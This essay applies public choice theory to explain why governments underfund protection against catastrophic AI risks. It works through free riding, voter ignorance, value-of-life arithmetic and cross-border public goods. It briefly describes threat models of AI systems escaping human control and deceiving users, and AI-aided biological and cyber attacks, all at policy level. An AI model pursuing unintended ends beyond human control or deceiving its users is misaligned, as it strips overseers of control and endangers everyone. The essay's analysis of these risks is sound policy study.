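# Which catastrophic AI risks states protect against too little, according to public choice theory

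## What public choice theory predicts about protection against disaster

Public choice theory is the study of political decisions as the choices of self-interested voters, politicians, officials and lobbies. Economists developed it in the 1950s and 1960s by applying tools they already used to study markets. It makes a fairly definite prediction that states will provide too little protection against certain kinds of catastrophe, including some that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause. Protection here means any spending, rule or enforcement that makes a catastrophe less likely or less harmful.

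### Public goods and free riding

The prediction starts from the theory of public goods. A public good, such as street lighting, is something that its supplier cannot stop anyone from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Much protection against catastrophe is a public good. For example, a system that catches a new virus early protects everyone in the city, including those who paid nothing for it.

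In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of such a good a society should have. Someone buying bread compares the benefit of one more loaf with its price. One more unit of a public good benefits everybody at once, so the benefits have to be added together, and the right quantity is the one at which their sum equals the cost of the last unit:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person (the most that person would pay for one more unit), n is the number of people, and MC is the marginal cost. Buchanan's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* points out that the same formula applies to bread, where every term except your own is zero because nobody else values your bread.

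Suppose a city of ten million people could add a station that tests sewage for new pathogens. It would cost $1 million a year, and each resident would value it at 50 cents. The benefits come to $5 million, so the city should build it. But no resident will spend $1 million on something worth 50 cents to them, and if a collector went from door to door, anyone could free ride by claiming to have no interest in the station while still enjoying its protection. Samuelson saw that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in the blog post *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017). David Hume had described the difficulty two centuries earlier, in an example that Michael Munger's introduction to public choice for Econlib (2026) also uses. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each knows that the work fails without him, but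 a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

In practice, the formula needs a correction for the effects of taxes. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls it the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis only where taxes do not distort people's choices. Real taxes change how much people work and what they buy, so a dollar of public money can cost society more than a dollar, and the right amount of protection may be somewhat smaller than the formula implies.

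An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A laboratory that spends less on containment keeps the savings, while its neighbours bear part of the risk of a leak, so left to itself it will take too little care. The traditional advice was for the government to pay for the station out of taxes and to regulate the laboratory.

### Why governments may not correct the failure

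Public choice began as a criticism of what Munger calls economists' "lazy habit" of finding a market failure and then calling on a benevolent, competent government to fix it. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of the field, thought this inconsistent. In *Politics and the Economic Nexus*, they asked why a person should "shift his psychological and moral gears" when moving from private life into politics. They did not claim that people are purely selfish, and they conceded that the assumption of self-interest would probably predict less well in politics than in markets. They objected that anyone who assumes sellers are selfish and ministers are selfless has already assumed that government will do better than the market.

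If people are much the same in markets and politics, the difference in results has to come from their incentives. William Shughart's Econlib entry on public choice illustrates this with flood defences. A house buyer bears the whole cost of the purchase and gets the whole benefit, but the costs and benefits of flood defences are shared across the community. Owners on the floodplain support the scheme, especially if everyone pays the same tax, while owners on the hill oppose it. If floodplain owners are the majority, the town may well build more defences than are worth the money. Public choice therefore predicts that governments will protect against disasters when the people in danger are voters who know about the danger, not that they will neglect every disaster.

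*The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) also proposes a stricter test for state action. Each person compares three costs: what they would suffer if everyone acted alone, what a voluntary agreement among those affected would cost, and what a government decision would cost. The last includes the risk of being outvoted, which is also an externality. The state should take over an activity only where a government decision has the lowest cost. For example, a colleague's choice of car colour may offend you slightly, but a law on car colours would be worse. The existence of an externality is therefore "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition" for government action. Protection against catastrophe passes this test more easily than most activities do, because millions of potential victims cannot negotiate a contract with each other or with whoever endangers them. Still, a clumsy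 rule against a remote danger can do more harm than the danger, so a government that leaves a hazard alone is not necessarily neglecting it.

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Anthony Downs (1957) explained why voters might fail to demand protection that is worth having. He assumed that parties make policy only to win votes, and asked how much a sensible voter would bother to learn. The value of political information to a voter is the gain from having the better party in office, multiplied by the chance that their vote decides the election. If the gain is $10,000 and the chance is one in ten million, the information is worth a tenth of a cent, far less than an hour of the voter's time. Most people therefore do best to learn only what they pick up from conversation and the news, which economists call rational ignorance.

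Downs held that it made no difference "how tremendous a loss" the wrong party would inflict. This matters for catastrophes, because the size of the danger might be expected to draw voters' attention. His claim is too strong for voters who care about strangers, since the loss they want to avoid grows with the number of people in danger and can make up for the tiny chance of casting the deciding vote. But Downs assumed that voters count only their own gains, and for such voters the claim holds over any ordinary range of stakes.

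In this account, a well-informed electorate is a public good, because everyone gains from the better policies it would produce, whether or not they informed themselves. A state can solve the free-rider problem in national defence by taxing people, but it cannot easily compel them to understand defence, because nobody can measure how well informed citizens are or agree on how well informed they should be. People do have a personal reason to learn if they enjoy it, expect an extremely close election, want to sway other voters, or lobby. Those who try to sway others or lobby usually have something to gain, and the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with large stakes also organise more easily than large groups with small ones.

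Downs (1960) argued in *Why The Government Budget Is Too Small in a Democracy* that democratic governments spend too little because voters notice their taxes but overlook remote benefits, so a party gains by cutting both. He thought much of the spending that politicians attack as waste provides real benefits that voters cannot easily see. He believed this affected even military protection. The US government gave up strong conventional forces and relied on nuclear weapons against the advice of Army planners, and Downs thought it did so mainly to avoid asking voters to pay for both.

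Public choice theory also gives reasons to expect governments to spend too much. In William Niskanen's theory of bureaucracy, agencies use their expertise to get the largest budget they can from less expert legislators. Farm subsidies are a standard example of spending that survives because few voters notice what it costs them. Downs agreed that agencies inflate their requests, but he expected governing parties to restrain them in order to win elections. A government can spend too much on farmers and too little on virus detection in the same year, and rational ignorance helps to explain both.

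### Underprovision and low spending

Underprovision means supplying so little protection that one more unit would be worth more to everyone affected, in total, than it would cost. In the city with the sewage stations, the first few stations might each be worth $5 million a year, and later ones less because they partly cover the same ground. If the tenth is worth exactly the $1 million it costs, the city should have ten. Having only six would be underprovision, while having fifteen would be wasteful because the last five would cost more than they are worth.

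Low spending on a hazard does not by itself show that a government provides too little protection. Spending nothing may be right if the risk is negligible or if nothing the government could buy would reduce it. Budgets also leave out protection that costs the treasury very little, such as a legal duty to report accidents. And a large budget may still be too small if the next million dollars would prevent far more than a million dollars' worth of harm. Showing underprovision requires a cost-benefit analysis that estimates what an extra unit of protection would achieve.

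"Everyone affected" includes foreigners and, on most readings, people not yet born. A government could therefore supply exactly the amount of protection that suits its present citizens and still provide too little by this standard, even if nobody in office has made a mistake.

### Five catastrophic AI risks

Five risks serve as the cases to which the theory is applied below:

- AI-aided biological attack: someone uses AI to design, make or spread a pathogen that kills on a very large scale.
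- AI-aided cyberattack on infrastructure: attackers use AI to disable power, water, hospitals or other systems on which many lives depend.
- Loss of control: AI systems pursue ends that people did not intend and can no longer stop.
- Seizure of power with AI: a small group, inside or outside government, uses AI to take over a state or to free itself from every check on its power.
- Gradual loss of human influence: people hand so much work and so many decisions to AI that they can no longer steer their own societies, though no attack or coup ever takes place.

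Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in the Australian government, gave the University of Tasmania's Giblin Lecture on the economics of such risks in May 2026. The lecture text, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), covers biological attack and loss of control at length, seizure of power more briefly, and cyberattack only in passing. It combines other people's research in a simple model and reports no new data.

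The model has two stocks. A is the stock of dangerous capability, and D is the stock of defensive capacity. For AI, A includes more powerful and more autonomous models, and D includes research on making them do what people want, testing before release, and institutions willing to slow deployment when warning signs appear. For biology, cheaper DNA synthesis adds to A, and rapid diagnostics and flexible vaccine platforms add to D. The probability of extinction, p, rises with A and falls with D. Mitigation effort, M, can work through either stock:

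dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

Both terms are negative. Screening synthetic DNA orders slows the growth of A, a new vaccine platform raises D, and each makes extinction less likely. The danger rises when A grows faster than D. In practice the two stocks are hard to separate, as Leigh acknowledges, because better biological modelling helps people design both vaccines and pathogens.

Leigh gives five reasons why M stays too low. First, future generations would lose the most from extinction, but they cannot vote, sue or pay for their own protection. Leigh notes that this reason matters only to those who give moral weight to people who do not yet exist. Second, countries free-ride because each pays for its own efforts, which also protect all the others. Third, firms and states gain profits or strategic advantage by adding to A, while the gains from adding to D spill over to their rivals.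 Fourth, there is no long record from which to estimate the risk, as there is for house fires. Fifth, politicians get little credit for prevention, because a policy such as tightening access to dangerous pathogen sequences succeeds when nothing happens. Voters also have little reason to study extinction, just as Downs argued they have little reason to study other issues.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Leigh stresses that officials may underestimate an uncertain risk, but sparse evidence can also lead them to overestimate it. The argument from future generations is strongest for extinction and much weaker for, say, a cyberattack from which a country recovers within a few years. The lecture's best evidence is for the neglect of prevention, and it comes from pandemics. Despite the warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, many rich countries met COVID-19 without enough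 protective equipment or testing capacity. Deliberate attacks have provided far less warning. Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. An official relying on that record would see little to fear. Leigh thinks attackers kept trying but lacked the capability, which AI may now be supplying.

### Four features that lead to neglect

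According to these arguments, states protect too little against risks whose harm is foreign, rare, late or diffuse. Each of these features leads decision-makers to ignore some of the benefits in Samuelson's sum. When the harm is foreign, many of the people whom protection would save vote in another country or do not vote at all. When it is rare, voters have no experience of it and officials cannot point to the disasters they prevented. When it is late, today's taxpayers bear the cost, but the benefit arrives after the politicians responsible have left office, and perhaps after everyone now alive has died. When it is diffuse, each potential victim has too small a stake to organise, while the few who would pay for prevention have a strong incentive to do so.

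## How much protection would be enough

Under Samuelson's rule, a government should keep adding protection until the last unit costs as much as it is worth to everyone affected combined. Applying the rule to dangers to life requires putting a money value on a lower chance of dying. Economists estimate this value from choices people already make, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job or how much they spend on smoke alarms.

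### The price of a small cut in risk

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. That $13 million is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) explains how its analysts calculate this value. The department's figure was $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025.

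Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, and a $100 billion programme lowers its probability by 1 in 10,000. The programme saves 34,000 lives in expectation, worth about $440 billion at $13 million each. The government should buy it, even if it counts only Americans alive today. But however large the risk, the spending isn't justified if the programme does little or nothing to reduce it. If the reduction were a hundred times smaller, the programme would save 340 lives in expectation, worth about $4.4 billion, and most of the $100 billion would be wasted.

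The calculation depends on the size of the cut. The size of the risk matters because it limits how much there is to cut.

American agencies have used benefit-cost analysis for decades under both parties, as The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* describes, but its role has shrunk recently. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting money values on the health benefits of its air-pollution rules. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency's reason was that such values suggested more certainty than it had. That objection is stronger for AI than for air pollution, because epidemiologists have long counted air pollution's victims.

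### A case that counts only living citizens

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the method to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They wrote partly in answer to longtermists, who stress the enormous number of people who will never live if humanity dies out. Shulman and Thornley think that argument would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny cuts in risk, and that voters would refuse to make them. They therefore ask which protections are worth buying for the sake of present citizens alone.

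They first estimate the probability of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each person's chance of dying in such an event is at least five in nine. An American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

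Their second premise is that useful protection is available to buy. They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, with nearly all of the money going to biology and at most $10 billion to AI. They judge that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand.

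A cut of that size saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, of which about 80%, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The package therefore passes the test even on assumptions chosen to count against it. Shulman and Thornley's own best guess is a cut of 0.5 points. With that cut, a more usual value of life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

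The total is little evidence about AI by itself, because the package might pass a cost-benefit test because of its biological part. But the AI part is cheap, so even a small reduction in risk would justify its cost. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion of AI safety work would pay for itself in benefits to living Americans if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000.

The argument is firmer for pandemics because it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic part of the package costs. Nobody can make the same calculation for loss of control, because it has never happened.

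### Spending as a share of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone, starting from a comparison with COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones accepts that 4% may not have been the right amount, and builds a model to estimate the right amount for AI.

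In the model a typical person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. At the end of a period, normally ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] βV

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β reduces V somewhat because it comes later. The best x is the one at which the last dollar would do as much good spent on consumption as it does spent on survival. Jones rearranges that condition into a rule of thumb, in which s is the share of income spent on protection:

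s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If η is 0.01, δ is 1% and v is 180, which Jones regards as cautious figures, the right amount to spend is 1.8% of GDP.

The full model starts from a 1% risk of extinction. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to people not yet born, then changes one assumption at a time.

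| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5 | 0.56% |

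Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP without concern for future people and 18.4% with it. In 33.1% of the runs without that concern, optimal spending was zero, because the risk was small and money did so little to reduce it that even the first dollar cost more than it brought. Lowering the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% is enough to produce this result, and so is making spending about five times less effective.

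These shares look too high for the values behind them. In the baseline, each American gives up 15.8% of income every year for ten years, or about $134,000 in total at Jones's figure of $85,000 of GDP per person. This lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to mismatch units, weighing ten years of spending against a life measured in single years of consumption. With the units matched, the first dollar spent in the baseline returns only about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk passes about 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount is roughly 8% of GDP a year. So the model supports very large budgets if the risk is several per cent, or if money buys more safety than Jones assumes, but not at a risk of 1%.

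### How large the risk is

Experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than the factor of five between 1% and 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares AI models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers who had estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. The researchers' median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%. The AI models agreed with each other much more closely, but Kauk warns that their answers probably echo what people have written.

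Some of the spread in the estimates comes from asking about different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities in the five years to 2030 at 21.5%. An event counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a bad cyberattack could count without killing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports much lower numbers for a much worse event, in which AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In its survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%.

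Better forecasts might settle the matter, but nobody knows which forecasters are more accurate. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of predicting world events) gave much lower odds of an AI catastrophe than specialists did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well on the 38 short-term questions that had come due. Forecasts also depend on how a question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median dates for two similar-sounding milestones in automation were more than 69 years apart. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a more basic assumption, remarking that work like Jones's takes it for granted that a misaligned superintelligence,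 one whose goals differ from ours, will harm people.

Even the low estimates justify some spending. If the chance of the event by 2030 is 0.08% and it would kill exactly a tenth of Americans, the expected loss is 27,200 lives, or about $350 billion at $13 million per life. A programme that removed one hundredth of the risk would be worth $3.5 billion, or $44 billion if the chance were 1%. A sceptic can therefore accept a budget in the billions and still reject one in the hundreds of billions.

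This doubt affects Shulman and Thornley's package more than their cautious assumptions suggest. If the risk is 1.85% per decade, the package has to remove about a twentieth of it to achieve the 0.1-percentage-point cut, but it has to remove more than half if the true risk is a tenth as large.

### What the next dollar achieves

The weakest premise is how much the spending would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley judge that a 0.1-point cut is "a low bar", and Jones picks a round number and varies it. The package costs $400 billion, about 1.4% of one year's American GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending that much lowers the risk by about 0.005 points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect. Part of this gap may reflect real differences, since their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war and selects the most promising projects, while Jones's formula includes no especially cheap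 early projects.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Gan models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI under a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year. In the main scenario, safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times, and each halving takes about three months using all of a laboratory's computing power. If the research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. The assumed productivity comes from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not from data.

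The panel of Saeri and colleagues estimated that the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would fall from 21.5% to 12% if companies and governments took "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps. But the question specified no measures or budget, so each expert may have imagined something different. The result suggests that experts think the risk can be reduced, but it doesn't show how much that would cost.

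Measures can also overlap, as the city's sewage stations did. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 1% risk from engineered pathogens that either safer laboratory practice or a monitoring network would halve. The first measure adopted removes half a percentage point, and the second removes only a quarter of a point. The benefit of a measure therefore depends on which others are already in place, so a case for more spending on AI safety has to name the measures it would fund.

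### Adding up small risks

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, typically around 1 in 10,000, and the example of the 340 million Americans uses a risk of that size. Valuing the whole population in the same way gives $4.4 quadrillion, about 150 years of American GDP, which nobody could pay. The method can price a small cut in the risk of extinction but not extinction itself, and it becomes less reliable as the cut for each person grows. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's risk by about 5 in 10,000 over the decade, which is not far outside the usual range. Jones argues that people would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, which is well outside that range.

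The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner thought that when a risk is minute, people's willingness to pay to avoid it falls faster than its probability. He therefore valued each life at only $50,000 when he assessed the remote chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) uses a standard value of $5 million instead and finds that accelerators then do very badly in the cost-benefit analysis. It rightly objects that cost-benefit analysis is useful partly because it protects decisions from people's confusion about tiny probabilities, and that lowering the value of life as the probability shrinks brings the confusion back.

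The sum may also leave out some of what people value. What they pay for a smoke alarm mostly reflects their wish to stay alive, whereas extinction would also take their children, friends and everything they hoped would outlast them. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) makes the stronger claim that destroying a whole system is worse than ten times the loss of a tenth of it, because nothing is left to recover. It treats the harm as infinite and concludes that we must do everything we can to avoid it. This rule does not help in setting a budget. A long delay to AI might lower one risk of extinction but raise another by holding up defences against pandemics, and if both harms are infinite, the rule gives no way to choose between them.

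In 2009, in work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman gave a more careful argument that the expected value of protection could be infinite. The poorer people are, the more an extra dollar is worth to them. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out a common formula in which that worth rises a hundredfold each time consumption falls to a tenth, if a parameter for risk aversion equals two. If each such fall is only ten times less likely than the one before, each worse disaster adds more to the expected value of protection than the milder one did, and the total has no limit. This result, which Weitzman called the dismal theorem, depends on the probability of extreme outcomes declining slowly as they get worse, and on consumption being able to fall arbitrarily close to zero. Setting a floor under consumption, which Weitzman linked to the value of a statistical life, makes the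 total finite but heavily dependent on where the floor is. For AI, the theorem is a reason to distrust any estimate that leaves out the worst cases, but it does not show that a government should spend without limit.

### What free riding leaves unexplained

Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so most of the benefit goes to foreigners when the United States helps to prevent a global catastrophe. But Shulman and Thornley's estimate of $646 billion in benefits includes only American lives. If their $400 billion package works as they expect, a government that cared only about its own citizens would buy it even if no other country contributed. Free riding between countries would then not be enough to explain why the United States does so little. For a country of 5 million people, the same 0.1-point cut in risk would be worth about $10 billion at the same value per life, far too little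 to justify paying $400 billion.

Free riding explains why a large state spends less on protection than would be best for the world. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The United States should reject it if it has to pay alone, but a group of countries sharing the cost should accept it. Yet they estimate that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risk from AI, far less than the United States should spend for its own benefit alone. If they are even roughly right about what the money would achieve, much of the American shortfall has domestic causes. They point to the same weak incentives for voters and politicians that Downs and Leigh described.

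## Risks that cross borders

The United States might gain from paying for global protection alone, but most countries are too small to, and there is no world government to tax everyone who would benefit. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett points out that a state can force its own citizens to pay for a public good, but states supply such goods to each other only voluntarily. Any agreement between states must be one that its members would rather keep than break. How far states fall short of providing enough protection depends on how their efforts combine.

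### How efforts combine

Cuts in greenhouse gases are a summation good, whose level depends on the total effort, so a tonne cut in one country counts as much as a tonne cut in another. The knowledge of how to make polio vaccine was a best-shot good, whose level depends on the largest single effort. A private American organisation paid for the research, and the whole world has used the results. The eradication of smallpox was a weakest-link good, whose level depends on the smallest effort, because the disease could spread again from any country that still had it.

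In a simple model, ten identical states can each supply an amount q of protection. Every unit is worth b to each state, and supplying q units costs a state q²/2, so the next unit costs it about q.

With a summation good, a self-interested state adds units until the next one costs as much as it benefits that state, which happens at q = b. But each unit also benefits the other nine states, so by Samuelson's rule the best amount for each state to supply is 10b. If b is 1, self-interested states supply one unit each, and each comes out 9.5 ahead (10 in benefits minus 0.5 in costs). If each supplied ten units, each would come out 50 ahead, so all of them would welcome an agreement to do so. But a state that went back to supplying one unit while the others kept supplying ten would come out 90.5 ahead.

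With a best-shot good, one state supplies the protection and the other nine do nothing. The supplier also stops at b because it has no reason to go further alone, though 10b would again be best for the ten together. If b is 1, supplying ten units would leave it 40 worse off than if nobody supplied anything, while the others would gain 90 in total. They would therefore have to pay it to supply that much. Even at b, the supplier gains less than each of the others (0.5 against 1), so each state may hold back in the hope that another will act.

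With a weakest-link good, any common level up to b is stable, because a state that does more than the others wastes its money and a state that does less lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. No state can therefore gain by free riding. The best common level is b, because raising a common level of q by one unit costs the ten states 10q in total and brings them benefits of 10b, which is worthwhile until q reaches b. But if each state expects the others to do nothing, each will sensibly do nothing too, and all ten can stay at zero. Each state needs assurance that the others will do their part, and the capacity to do its own.

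| Type of good | What the states supply on their own | What would be best for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | b each | 10b each |
| Best-shot | b from one state, nothing from the rest | 10b from one state, nothing from the rest |
| Weakest-link | Any common level from 0 to b | b each |

People in laboratory experiments behave much as the theory predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. But their participants moved in turn, so a later player could match what an earlier one had given. Governments often cannot see how careful other governments are being, so it is harder for them to be confident that others will do their part.

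Weakest-link goods are also harder to provide when states differ. Suppose nine states value each unit at 1, while the tenth, which is poor or believes itself safe, values it at only 0.2. The tenth stops at 0.2, and the others gain nothing by doing more. The best common level is now 0.92. The nine could reach it by paying the tenth about 0.26 to cover its loss. The extra protection would be worth about 2.85 to the nine together, after their own protection costs. But each of them would rather leave the payment to the other eight, so there is also a free-rider problem in paying to strengthen the weakest link.

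This problem nearly caused the smallpox eradication campaign to fail. According to figures Barrett cites, eradication saves the United States alone about $150 million a year, mostly because Americans no longer need the vaccine. Yet international assistance to the campaign totaled $98 million over about ten years, and rich countries gave little beyond what the World Health Organization's rules required.

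### Which AI protections work in which way

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply the three types to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report by researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two leading Chinese universities and several other institutions. They treat breakthroughs in safety research as best-shot goods. For instance, a reliable way to detect when an AI system deceives its users would help every developer in the world once somebody published it.

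Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, compares technical safety research with defence against asteroids, which at least one large country would probably find worth funding alone. He expects a government to make a serious attempt at safety research, provided that governments are not racing each other. The comparison is a little too hopeful. Deflecting an asteroid either succeeds or fails, and a large country's own benefit may well exceed the whole cost. Safety research has no point at which it is complete, and a country that counts only its own benefit will stop funding it while more research would still be worthwhile for the world.

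Research is also not a pure best-shot good. Nobody knows which approach will work, so ten teams trying different ones have a better chance than one team with a large budget, and their efforts partly add up. Countries can share the cost of such work, as European governments did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN by treaty in 1953, because no single country would have gained enough to build it alone.

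Preventing the release of a dangerous model is close to a weakest-link good. If nine countries ban the release of a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but a tenth allows it, people in all ten are in danger. The same holds for companies that make DNA to order, since an attacker needs only one supplier that does not check its customers. Barrett classes defence against biological terrorism as a weakest-link good, and expects countries to spend too little on preventing attacks and more on limiting the damage to themselves, for example by stockpiling vaccines, which a country can rely on even when it cannot be sure of laboratories abroad.

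Only a few countries can currently train the most capable models. Having so few countries to watch makes agreement easier, but it also gives those countries a special responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global good could play down that responsibility. They also warn that developers may move to countries with looser rules. If developers do move, strict rules in one country can turn another into the weakest link.

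Shared monitoring can be a summation good or a weakest-link good, depending on its purpose. If the purpose is to estimate how often a type of AI system fails, each country's accident reports make the common record more useful, and reports from half the world may be enough. Blomquist and colleagues class monitoring as a weakest-link good because unsafe development in one unwatched country can harm everyone. Detecting a new disease also depends on every country, since reports from half the world don't help if the first case appears in the other half. China concealed the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. Barrett notes that China broke no rule by keeping quiet, because international law then required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

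Cyberattacks on infrastructure fit the theory of cross-border neglect less well. A published patch for a flaw in widely used software is a best-shot good, since one patch can protect every country that installs it. But a country that installs the patch in its own power stations keeps most of the benefit, so free riding between countries doesn't explain a failure to install it.

Loss of control is the hardest case to classify because it involves all three types of public good. Discovering a method for keeping AI systems under control would be a best-shot good, making every developer use it would be a weakest-link good, and watching for early signs of trouble would be partly a summation good. Success with one would not make up for failure with another, since a safe design does not protect anyone from a laboratory that ignores it.

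Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which gives states a reason not to share it. For example, a technique for seeing how a model reaches its answers may help developers supervise the model and improve it. Blomquist and colleagues think that countries can share testing procedures, plans for responding to accidents and shutdown mechanisms fairly safely. They think research on making advanced AI do what people intend is harder to share safely, because it often requires advanced AI and may help to build it. If a government keeps such research secret, only its own developers can use it to make AI safer, however valuable it would be elsewhere.

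### Who pays when states are unequal

In 1966 Mancur Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser tried to explain, in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, why the United States paid such a large share of NATO's costs. Suppose a large country and a small one share a defence that costs $2 billion a unit. The large country values the first unit at $10 billion and each further unit at $2 billion less than the one before. The small country values every unit at a quarter as much. It would buy two units on its own. But the large country buys five for itself, and a sixth would be worth nothing to either country, so the small country buys none. The large country therefore pays the full cost but gets only 80% of the benefits.

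Olson and Zeckhauser therefore predicted that the member with the most to gain from a shared good would pay a disproportionate share of its cost. As predicted, NATO's larger members tended to spend a larger part of their national income on defence in 1964. For AI, the theory predicts that the United States will pay more than its share of the world's protection, which can be tested by comparing national safety budgets. Blomquist and colleagues draw on Olson's related idea of a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough to supply the good whatever the others do. They also warn that great powers acting separately may provoke each other into a race.

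From the 1970s onwards, the economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors amended the theory, arguing that military spending yields joint products, some of which benefit the whole alliance and some only the country that pays. A nuclear deterrent protects every ally, while a coastguard mostly protects one coast and soldiers can also help with floods at home. As more of the benefit stays at home, each country's spending comes closer to matching what it gets, and small countries can leave less to large ones.

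Many protections against AI risks have joint products of this kind. A national centre that tests AI models can tell its government which ones are safe to buy and show its security services what attackers may soon be able to do. A mid-sized country may find these benefits worth the cost even if it ignores the benefits to other countries. Sandler's amendment therefore gives a reason to expect less free riding than Olson and Zeckhauser predicted.

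The incentive to fund safety research is less reassuring when it comes from gaining an advantage over a rival. A government that funds safety research because the same research improves its weapons will spend more than the simple theory of public goods predicts, but it will publish less, and other countries may respond by speeding up their own programmes.

### When caution costs a lead

In the ten-state model, a state that neglects protection gains only the money it saves. If AI brings military and economic power, such a state may also gain a lead over more careful ones. Barrett later added mutual restraint to his list of global public goods, a category for goods that countries supply by refraining from something, such as using nuclear weapons. Wulfsohn, who applies the list to AI, explains that restraint needs no funding but that agreements about it are difficult to enforce. He thinks an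 agreement between governments not to seize the benefits of advanced AI for themselves would belong in this category.

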